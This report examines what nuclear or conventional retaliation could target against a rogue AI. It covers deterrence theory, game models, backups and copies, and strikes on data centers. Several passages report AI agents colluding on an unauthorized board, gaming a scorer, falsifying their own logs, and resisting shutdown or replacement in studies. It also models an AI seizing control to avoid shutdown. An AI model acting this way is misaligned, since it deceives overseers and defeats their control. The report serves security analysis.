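# What retaliation against a nuclear-armed rogue AI would target

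## How nuclear retaliation works, and what is different when the attacker is an AI

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments developed it for use against one another, on the assumption that an attacker has cities, a population and territory that a counterstrike could destroy. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests, would have none of these. If such a system got hold of nuclear weapons and used one, the country it hit might have thousands of warheads but no obvious target for them. No AI has ever held a nuclear weapon, and few writers have addressed this case directly, so much of the reasoning about it has to rely on strategy developed for states.

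### The threat between states

Retaliation is a strike that answers an attack, whether to punish the attacker, disable it or restore deterrence. The threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack, and for that a state needs weapons that would survive one. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) examines how artificial general intelligence would affect the balance between nuclear powers. It starts from the premise that the superpowers have a "second strike", meaning enough weapons to hit back after a nuclear attack. The United States spreads its arsenal over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so an enemy would have to find and destroy all three at once to prevent retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, speaking on the 80,000 Hours podcast, called second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence.

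To pose an effective threat, surviving weapons must be able to reach something the opponent would hate to lose. Planners call this holding a target at risk. The opponent also has to believe the threat, and many nuclear threats fail because it doesn't. Goldstein and Salib point out that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with a nuclear strike over the invasion of Ukraine, because for Americans the stakes did not justify risking a Russian counterstrike. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's undersecretary for policy, made a similar complaint about large strategic options in August 2026, saying that political leaders might well refuse to use one, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Strategists use the term self-deterrence for holding back from a threatened strike because of the consequences for oneself.

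All of this also supposes an opponent who weighs costs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Planning for the Unthinkable*, a primer on how nuclear-armed states choose targets, call deterrence "a reaction in the mind of the adversary" rather than a capability. A toy version of that reaction fits on one line. Suppose an attacker expects to gain G from striking, puts the chance of retaliation at p, and would lose C if it came. The attacker holds back if

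p × C > G.

A state can raise p, the probability of retaliation, by hiding its submarines well and by having a reputation for keeping its word. It can raise C, the attacker's loss from retaliation, by targeting things the opponent values highly. Real leaders misjudge all three quantities in the formula, but it still shows that deterrence requires a large C, because p cannot go above 1. If an attacker would lose nothing it cares about, C is zero, and even certain retaliation would not deter it.

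### Punishment, denial and what the weapons aim at

The formula describes deterrence by punishment, which prevents an attack by threatening to destroy something the attacker values. Deterrence by denial works on the other side of the inequality, shrinking the expected gain by making the attack unlikely to succeed. This difference matters a good deal when the attacker is a machine, because denial requires only that the attacker care whether its plan works, not that it mind losing anything.

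Strategists sort targets in a similar way. Countervalue targets are things the enemy values, classically its cities and industry. The best-known countervalue threat is "assured destruction", which Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, declared to be the standard for American forces. NIPP (2023), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, records that he also said, less openly, that the country had more limited options. Counterforce targets are the enemy's weapons and the systems that control them, such as missile silos, bomber bases and command posts. Planners usually count the enemy's leaders as counterforce targets too. In a war, hitting these targets serves what the Pentagon calls damage limitation, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains as defeating enemy nuclear forces by destroying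 them on the ground, intercepting them in the air or disabling them by other means.

The categories overlap in practice, because a "counterforce" strike, which is aimed at military targets, can also kill many civilians. Some of these targets are in cities. In *Two Myths about Counterforce*, published in War on the Rocks, James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that Russia's National Defense Control Center is in downtown Moscow and the headquarters of China's missile force is in northwest Beijing. Strikes on remote targets can also cause mass casualties. China built three new silo fields in the desert, the nearest of them 700 kilometers from Beijing. A study that Acton cites estimated that strikes on them would kill millions of people if the population took shelter and tens of millions if it did not. Most of the dead would be in Beijing,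 which is typically downwind.

Analysts disagree about whether counterforce strikes would achieve their aim. In *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton argues that the United States should stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and enemy leaders altogether, because the forces are too hard to destroy and trying to destroy them pushes an opponent to fire them while it still can.

The newest public account of American nuclear targeting is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), which summarizes President Biden's guidance. Under that guidance, planners must above all hold at risk what adversaries value most. They must also keep the counterforce capabilities that would reduce an adversary's ability to use nuclear weapons. The guidance does not rely on a countervalue approach, and it requires every plan to comply with the law of armed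 conflict.

A state can threaten what its enemy values most and still reject countervalue targeting if the enemy's leaders value other things more than their population. Four former officials whom Acton quotes hold that the leadership in Moscow prizes military power, political control and possibly its own survival, all of which a state can threaten without targeting the population. The most recent US war plan that is even partly public dates from 2009, and its target categories fit this theory: military forces, weapons-of-mass-destruction infrastructure, military and national leadership, and war-supporting infrastructure.

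The guidance may soon change. In August 2026 Colby confirmed that the Pentagon was reviewing it, but said there was no change to announce and that the review would not be public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Officials want additional limited options for regional wars, and NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on damage limitation. Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reported that in late November two Democratic senators were still urging the defense secretary to drop the plans.

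None of the published guidance covers a rogue AI. The Department of Defense describes its approach as "tailored deterrence", fitted to a particular adversary's goals, doctrine and leaders' perceptions, and the adversaries it names are Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It keeps deliberate plans for specified nuclear-armed opponents and leaves other crises to what it calls adaptive planning. An AI with a bomb would presumably fall under adaptive planning, so officers would be choosing targets after the first explosion. The AI might well be running on machines in a non-nuclear state that keeps its obligations under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and the United States promises not to use nuclear weapons against such states.

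### The case

From here on, this report uses an invented and deliberately simple scenario. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, controls several nuclear weapons. It has used one against a nuclear-armed state, keeps the rest in reserve, and is making demands. The government it attacked knows that an AI was responsible and that no rival state was behind the launch. The AI runs on compute, meaning chips and the machines that hold them. Anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of the AI's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) can run it again.

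The assumption that the attacker is known is generous, since the first hours of a real crisis would go largely to identifying it. The assumption that the AI makes demands also matters, because it means that the AI wants something humans can grant or refuse, and that it expects a government to weigh costs. The AI is itself practicing deterrence by punishment when it threatens human cities. Humans are ideal opponents for that strategy, and the difficulty is entirely in using it against the AI.

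The response to a nuclear attack does not have to be nuclear. American policy counts a nuclear attack of any scale as a "strategic attack", so one weapon would be enough to put nuclear options before the president, but the 2024 guidance also calls for greater use of non-nuclear forces where they would be enough. It requires every plan for answering a limited attack to include some idea of how to prevent a larger one. Instead of trying to punish the AI, a government might also order a strike to remove its ability to act, whether or not the AI cares about what it loses.

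An AI might get nuclear weapons by taking over part of a state's arsenal. Goldstein and Salib consider an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders, but they doubt that it would be easy, because the weapons run on old technology and are not connected to any network. They worry more that states afraid of losing their deterrent might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically, which would raise the risk of a rogue launch. An AI might instead pay, deceive or threaten the people who have custody of the weapons. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) imagines AI agents that hire humans and forge messages between governments, though to stir up a crisis rather than to get a warhead. The AI might also have weapons built for it, but this looks like the slowest route, since it requires fissile material and a great many people. The route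 matters to the rest of the argument only because weapons still inside a state's own bases are easier to find.

### How real this is

Nothing close to this scenario has happened, and governments say they intend to keep it from happening. The 2024 guidance promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed human control over that decision in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* recounts that Congress has written a version of the principle into law and that the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026. These commitments limit the control governments choose to give an AI, but they don't address an AI that takes control without permission.

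AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that a fixation on AI launching nuclear weapons has crowded out more realistic threats. It also discusses a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. That figure is alarming, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could acquire a bomb or would want to.

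The closest thing to real evidence of AI systems acting together against instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they discovered one another through a shared software repository. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so more to learn how the automated scorer worked than to steal the answers.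 One agent acted as an organizer and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

The investigators had six days on site and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so the finer numbers are uncertain. The agents under investigation were also trying to get a passing score, which is very different from holding a city to ransom. But some of them risked failing their own task by running experiments to produce information for the group. They may have been giving up little, because agents that took such risks sometimes believed they had already spoiled their chances. Even so, a threat against any single running copy would have done little to deter them.

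Prompted by this summer's incidents, Panda revisits the old problem of catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party sets two nuclear-armed states against each other. In earlier versions, the third party was a smaller state or a terrorist group. Panda suggests that it could now be a "self-sovereign" AI, one that earns the money to pay for its own computing and is therefore much harder to shut down than a model on a known cluster. Such an AI might pose as a trusted online analyst and publish false evidence that one side had moved its warheads. It would not need access to a nuclear weapon, and Panda expressly distinguishes this scenario from a loss of control inside a nuclear force. Panda also expects that a frightened government might mistake the AI for its adversary's tool, a possibility that the case above excludes. On present evidence, Panda's scenario is the more plausible danger because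 the AI would have to do much less. But the conflict would still be between two states with cities, so the old logic of retaliation would still apply.

The four target categories in the 2009 war plan do not obviously fit an AI. The AI has weapons of mass destruction, but a government may not know where they are. It has no army in the usual sense and no leader in a bunker. Its war-supporting infrastructure is data centers and power lines, many of which belong to the people it attacked. A government that decides to strike back may therefore have no clear target.

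## Whether a rogue AI can be punished at all

The missing target is partly a practical problem, because a government may not know where a rogue AI is running. It is also unclear what, if anything, the AI would mind losing. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the paper on second strikes discussed earlier, comes closest to dealing with this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power.

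### Why limits on war need two similar sides

Most wars stop well short of the worst that both sides could do. Goldstein takes the explanation from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose books shaped much of nuclear strategy. Enemies who don't trust each other, and may not even be talking, still settle on limits that both can see, such as a river, a border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Schelling called these focal points. They tend to hold when each side can answer a breach in kind. McNamara relied on this in 1962 when he said American forces should target an enemy's military, not its people, which would give the enemy "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities.

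Humans would badly want a rogue AI to spare their cities, but they may have nothing similar to spare in return. Goldstein argues that if any general-purpose AI system could join the fighting, there is no line between AI soldiers and AI civilians. There may also be no AI cities, farms or homes.

Goldstein models the choice between total and limited war as a game in which each side does best by matching the other. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

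| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fight a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humans fight a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 0.4 by holding back too and only 0.3 by going all out. If the AI goes all out, humans get 0.1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. So both total war and limited war are stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. If humans put the chance of AI restraint at q, holding back is worth 0.4q to them and going all out is worth 0.1 + 0.2q, so they should hold back only if q is above one half. Focal points normally raise q enough, but an AI that has just destroyed a city has lowered it.

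Goldstein also assumes that total war hurts the AI exactly as much as it hurts humans, lowering the AI's payoff from 0.4 to 0.1. This assumption matters because an AI that lost little when humans fought without limits would have no reason to limit its own attacks in exchange for humans limiting theirs.

### A cluster for a city

Goldstein's remedies try to create the missing symmetry. Humans could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. They could also give AIs physical bodies, or clearly separate civilian AIs from military ones. The remedy closest to nuclear targeting draws on the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that "price lists" for military acts be published. In Goldstein's version, each human city might be matched to a compute cluster, a large group of linked computers that run AIs.

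In the invented case, the list would work roughly as follows. After the AI destroys one city, the government destroys the cluster listed beside that city, announces that its retaliation for the attack is complete, and points to the next line of the list. The attraction is that the AI knows in advance what it will lose if it destroys a second city, and can see that the first reprisal is not the start of an unlimited war.

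But an AI that knows what retaliation to expect will still attack a second city if it expects to gain more from the attack than it would lose with a second cluster. Deterrence therefore depends on whether a cluster is worth as much to an AI as a city is to a state, and mostly it doesn't seem to be. A state values a city largely for its people, who cannot be replaced or moved elsewhere in a few minutes. An AI would presumably value a cluster for the work the cluster does, and if it could rent or seize another one, it would lose only some time. A cluster is more like a state's factories and power stations, whose loss would matter less to most governments than the loss of a capital city.

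The comparison is stronger if compute is scarce. If the model were so large that only a handful of sites could run it, and the AI couldn't get into the others, losing one site would be a serious setback and losing them all would leave it nowhere to run. Giving AIs territory might help for the same reason, since an AI that had built up something of its own in one place would have something to protect. But humans would have to arrange this before a crisis, with systems willing to live there, because a rogue AI that had already taken nuclear weapons could refuse to move.

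### Two views of whether threats would work

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, doubt that deterrence would work at all. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behavior to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and "even kinetic force" may lose their effect.

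These are two separate arguments. The first is that the AI would not respond to incentives the way a government does. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the AI as "self-preserving", because something that tries to preserve itself has at least one thing to lose. The second, much stronger argument is that the AI would respond to incentives but could escape the punishment.

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, rejects the first argument and largely accepts the second. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy or steal it. If it steals the zinc, the humans can do nothing or impose a sanction, which means taking the zinc back and punishing the AI, for instance by capping its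 electricity and compute or cutting off its internet access.

There are three possible endings:

- The AI trades. It gets E_a and the humans get E_h, their best result.
- The AI steals and the humans do nothing. It gets S_a, and the humans suffer a harm of H_h.
- The AI steals and the humans impose the sanction. The AI suffers P_a, and the humans bear a cost of C_h.

Theft that goes unpunished is best for the AI, trade is second best and punishment is worst, so S_a > E_a > −P_a. We can solve the game by working backward from the last move, when the humans decide how to respond to a theft. They compare what they would lose by sanctioning the AI, C_h, with the harm of letting the theft go, H_h. If C_h is smaller than H_h, they will impose the sanction. The AI can foresee this, so it trades, because E_a > −P_a. If C_h is larger than H_h, they will let the theft go. The AI can foresee this as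 well, so it steals, because S_a > E_a.

In the second case, the AI would steal however large the punishment P_a was, because it knows the humans would hurt themselves by carrying out the threat. Thompson concludes more broadly that even a misaligned AI responds to incentives, since an AI with almost any goal will want to reach it by the most efficient route. That conclusion seems right, if limited, and it doesn't require the AI to feel fear or have anything like human values.

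But Thompson then drops the assumption that humans can impose sanctions, and considers an AI far stronger than any government, which can undo or evade whatever humans try. Sanctions on such an AI fail, much as Generous and colleagues expect, so the disagreement is mainly about how powerful the AI is. The AI in the invented case is somewhere in between. It still depends on chips and electricity that people supply, but its remaining bombs could make C_h very large.

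Punishment is also harder for a destroyed city than for the stolen zinc in Thompson's first model, because humans can take back zinc but not a city. In that model, imposing the sanction cancels the harm of the theft, so humans compare C_h with H_h. After a nuclear attack, they have suffered H_h whatever they do next, and retaliation adds C_h. Thompson uses the same payoffs in the model of a very powerful AI, where humans who attempt a sanction lose both amounts and therefore never attempt one. For a destroyed city, these payoffs apply even if the AI is fairly weak. Retaliation then makes sense only if it changes the AI's next decision or removes its ability to carry one out.

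A government can refuse the AI's demands, which is a partial equivalent of taking back the zinc. Refusal would deny the AI what it hoped to gain from the attack without destroying anything.

### What an AI could lose

The most obvious thing to threaten is the AI's continued operation. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) treats shutdown as a loss of future reward. That loss can be large for an AI that cares about the distant future. Suppose an AI earns one unit of reward at every step and values each step at 99% of the one before. Its future is worth 100 units if it is never shut down, but only about 50 if it faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step.

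The same sums also give the AI a reason to fight. In Saklakov's model, an AI that seizes control removes the risk of shutdown for good, so it should do so whenever the cost of the takeover is below about 49 units. The model assumes the takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look better than it would be in practice. Still, it points to a weakness in threatening to destroy an AI, because a threat deters only if the opponent can avoid the punishment by behaving well. After a nuclear attack, hardly any government would be willing to leave the AI running, and the AI would be foolish to believe one that promised to. If the AI expects to be destroyed either way, the threat gives it no reason to hold back its next weapon.

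A compromise in which the AI accepts some human control would be difficult for a related reason. Goldstein points out that agreeing to an off-switch weakens the AI, leaving it less able to make the humans keep their side of the deal.

Threatening the AI's compute would be less drastic. A government could destroy part of its hardware and offer to spare the rest, so the AI would still have something to protect. How much the loss would matter to the AI depends on how quickly it could replace the hardware and whether it was in a hurry.

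Copies weaken both of these threats. If the AI has saved its weights in several places, a strike on one machine ends one running copy and destroys whatever that copy had not yet saved. The others carry on with the same goal. Thompson's payoffs can illustrate the effect, with some invented numbers. Let S_a be 10, E_a be 6 and P_a be 5, and suppose the AI is unsure whether the humans will follow through. It will trade if it puts the chance of a sanction at or above

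(S_a − E_a) / (S_a + P_a),

which here is 4/15, or about 27%. If backups reduce P_a to zero, the threshold rises to 40%. If the AI can also keep what it took, and still ends up with 6 after the humans have done their worst, then only a certain sanction would make it even indifferent between stealing and trading. How many copies a government would have to find and destroy is a question about data centers.

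Thompson draws almost the opposite lesson from backups. An AI that can always be restored has a very long future, so it should be patient. A patient AI that lives off human production has a reason not to destroy it, and Thompson shows that it would take a share every year rather than seize everything once. Backups make an AI harder to hurt with a single strike, but they also give it a larger stake in the long run.

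The remaining target is progress toward the AI's goal, which any goal-directed system must care about almost by definition. Having copies doesn't protect the AI if they all want the same result, because anything that spoils that result hurts them all. In Thompson's last model, humans cannot resist the AI but can threaten to produce only enough for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it is patient enough, it pays in advance. Governments could try withholding chips and power in a similar way. But an AI with nuclear weapons might threaten people until they went back to work, an option the AI in Thompson's model doesn't have.

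To threaten the AI's goal, a government also has to know what that goal is. The AI's demands would offer some clues, but they might equally be a bluff or concern only something the AI needs to reach that goal.

A rogue AI might also care about other AIs. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models were given a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven acted to preserve the other model. If a rogue AI behaved the same way, other AIs would be something like the AI civilians that Goldstein finds missing. But those AIs would mostly be systems that people were using, and threatening them would be a strange way to punish the rogue AI.

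### Ignoring threats on purpose

An AI with plenty to lose might still refuse to give way, because giving way invites threats. Carrying out a strike would harm the government that threatened it, and the government takes that risk in the hope that the AI will back down. If the AI is known never to back down, the government has nothing to gain from the threat. From the outside, such an AI would look much like one that had nothing to lose.

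The post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a move of this kind between two AIs, Alice and Bob, who will bargain over some resource and can each commit beforehand to how they will bargain. Bob gains by locking in a high demand only if he expects Alice to adjust to it. So Alice might cut off the channel through which she would learn Bob's commitment until she can make the commitment she wants. This is risky because Bob can do the same.

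Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk) how such a standoff can end with both sides carrying out punishments that neither wanted. This happens when each side commits itself before it knows what the other has committed to, and the two commitments turn out to be incompatible, as in a game of chicken where both drivers are confident that the other will swerve. Being smarter or better at making credible promises doesn't fully solve this, because somebody has to commit under uncertainty.

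Clifton also considers agents for which conflict is hardly bad at all. A spiteful agent values harm to its opponent, which offsets some of its own losses. Clifton thinks pure spite is unlikely, but even a little would matter here, because a government that bombs a data center on its own soil hurts its own people, and a spiteful AI would see that harm as partly making up for its losses.

Clifton discusses a proposal to make threats less harmful. Developers would give an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it reacted to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. In principle, governments could threaten a rogue AI that still had such a goal with something harmless and easy to do. This is a hopeful extrapolation, because the surrogate goal would have to survive whatever made the AI go rogue.

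Neither work recommends that AIs ignore threats, and neither deals with a government facing nuclear attack. But their reasoning suggests that a capable AI might be hard to punish even if its losses would be real. It also suggests that ignoring threats protects an AI only against an opponent who is trying to influence its decisions, which a government doesn't need to do if it destroys the machines controlling a missile.

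### What current models do

In an early test of whether AI models resist being turned off, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) found that some did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda objected that the models might just have been following conflicting instructions, according to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026).

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer tests, deals with part of that problem. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software work. It tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorized operator.

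The models mostly stopped when asked. The rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of coding problems, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on those tasks rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Much of the resistance therefore seems to depend on whether a model can confirm who is asking.

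The models gave fairly mundane reasons. Some cited a suspicious-looking request, and others cited a wish to finish the job. When Kimi K3 was told that its budget was nearly used up and that it should terminate immediately, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This is weak evidence of a will to survive, but it is a useful warning about threats, because the prospect of being stopped made the model hurry.

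Migliarini and colleagues tested for self-preservation differently, by giving 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a somewhat better system might replace an existing one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. A model showed bias if it argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for switching in the second. The rate of bias ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models were above 40%. Some of this may come from models arguing for whichever side they were given. The bias fell when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model itself. That result matters more to someone threatening a rogue AI, which might not much mind losing a copy if it thought of its copies in that way.

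These experiments measure whether a model obeys an order to stop or favors its own survival. They don't directly test deterrence, which depends on whether the prospect of a loss makes a model refrain from some other action. Biyani and colleagues note that their agents were pursuing goals that users had given them, and that agents with misaligned goals of their own might resist more.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London studied threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete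 surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The 95% figure mentioned earlier comes from this study and is the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Individual models did so less often, from 64% of games for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the simulation pushed an already extreme move to the top of the scale.

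Nuclear threats seldom worked. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats, signals and actual use, where the opponent's next move was visible. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those that reached tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The closest they came was returning to the starting position, which they did in 6.9% of choices.

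Those figures would worry a government that hoped to restore deterrence with one limited strike. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost all of them, but under a time limit it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won 75% of its games. An ultimatum with a set hour for an AI's destruction could create the same kind of pressure.

But these models were playing human leaders, with territory and populations that existed only in the text. A model whose cities were destroyed lost nothing outside the game. The results are therefore better evidence of how language models write about nuclear crises than of what a rogue AI would give up to protect itself. Such an AI might have been trained differently, and it would know that the missiles were real. It could be more cautious than Payne's models or much less cautious.

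### From punishing to disabling

A government in the invented case would have to decide without knowing what the AI valued, whether losing a copy troubled it, or whether it had decided in advance to ignore threats. A strike based on guesses about these things might work, but the government would be killing people, and perhaps provoking another attack, without knowing whether its guesses were right.

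A disabling strike, meant to remove the AI's ability to act, doesn't require such a theory. The government needs to know where the AI is running, what it depends on and how it would send an order to launch. These physical facts may be very hard to find, but intelligence agencies know how to look for facts of this kind.

Aiming to disable the AI rather than punish it also changes what a government should say. Szilard's price list is useless unless the AI has read it, whereas a plan to disable the AI is safer if the AI hasn't seen it. Generous and colleagues warn that developers already train models on published methods for detecting malicious AI behavior, which they compare to handing an adversary one's war plans. They recommend tighter secrecy, the study of rogue AI on isolated machines, and trained teams with equipment already in place. These measures are meant for finding and stopping an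 AI, and hardly any of them would help to punish one.

Disabling an AI can still deter it by denial, if it expects to lose its weapons before it gains anything from them. But disabling has to meet a higher standard than punishment does. Destroying one of an AI's ten clusters might be enough to make it reconsider, if punishment can influence it at all. The same strike would fail to disable the AI if a copy in any of the other nine clusters could still launch a weapon.

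## Striking data centers

A data center supplies an AI with chips, electricity, cooling and a connection to the outside world. An AI's weights are only a file on a disk until chips run them, so a government that wanted to disable a rogue AI would look first at the buildings that hold most of the chips. These buildings have addresses, so they are easy to find, and drones can hit them. "The cloud" runs on data centers, although people talk about it as if nobody could touch it, as Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune.

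### Where the machines are

In September 2026, *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI finds the sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then estimates each one's computing capacity. A strike on all 86 would leave over half of the world's AI compute untouched, though governments surely know of more sites.

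Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The 99 sites in one Epoch AI count range from under 50 megawatts of power, enough for a small city, to over 1,000. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest targets are becoming more valuable.

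The form of a strike therefore depends heavily on which government carries it out. If the AI had attacked the United States, most of the world's AI compute would be on American soil, and officials could start by calling five companies and sending engineers to turn off the power. If it had attacked Russia or China, most of that compute would be inside another nuclear-armed state.

A map of the chips would also not show which ones the AI was running on. A rogue system could be renting machines under a false name in a building that mostly serves banks. It need not be near the company that trained it, because the leading AI developers probably don't use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing network addresses as one way to find the right machines, but warns that the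 search could be very difficult or effectively impossible.

### What one copy needs

The companies with the strongest models don't publish their size, so any estimate of the hardware needed to run one copy is rough. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them could barely hold the weights. A second server would leave room for the model's working memory. Together, the two servers would draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, about as much as sixteen American homes use on average.

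Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2026) estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip that computes about as fast as the H200. At sixteen chips per copy, that would be enough to run roughly a million copies of the invented model. A real frontier model might need several times more or less hardware, but the world's chips could still run a very large number of copies. Training such a model takes a very large number of chips working together for weeks or months, but once it is trained, a single copy can run on a tiny fraction of the world's hardware.

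### Conventional or nuclear

The main advantages of nuclear weapons over conventional explosives against a building are that they can destroy targets protected by concrete or rock and can miss by a long way and still work. Neither advantage matters much against a typical data center, which is large, lightly built and stationary. An attacker doesn't have to hit the chips, because they stop working without power or cooling, and the transformers and cooling equipment are close by.

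Data centers have little protection against attack from the air. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how rival states should handle the race to build superhuman AI, says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles.

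A 100-kiloton nuclear warhead exploding over a data center at the most damaging height would wreck most ordinary buildings within about three kilometers. Near a city, almost all of those buildings would be homes, shops and offices. A few cruise missiles could disable the same data center and leave most nearby buildings standing.

Some sites might be hard to destroy with conventional weapons. A campus covering several square miles might need dozens of them, and a deeply buried site might survive them all. Time is the more serious problem. A bomber can take many hours to reach another continent. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour, but the long-range ballistic missiles that the United States keeps ready carry nuclear warheads. A government that believed it had to destroy distant sites within the hour might therefore have only nuclear weapons that were fast enough. It could avoid this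 by placing conventional weapons within range beforehand.

### What happened in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls it the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, citing the Uptime Institute. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, as Haranas reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

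AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites within 100 kilometers of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from putting out fires. The outages affected banking, payments, and other services.

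At first AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). More strikes followed, including another on Bahrain a few weeks later and one in early April that left several zones "hard down". Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* adds that shock waves and fires had spread the damage to sensitive equipment, that cooling systems had failed, and that a chip shortage could slow repairs. By then, AWS was saying recovery would take several months.

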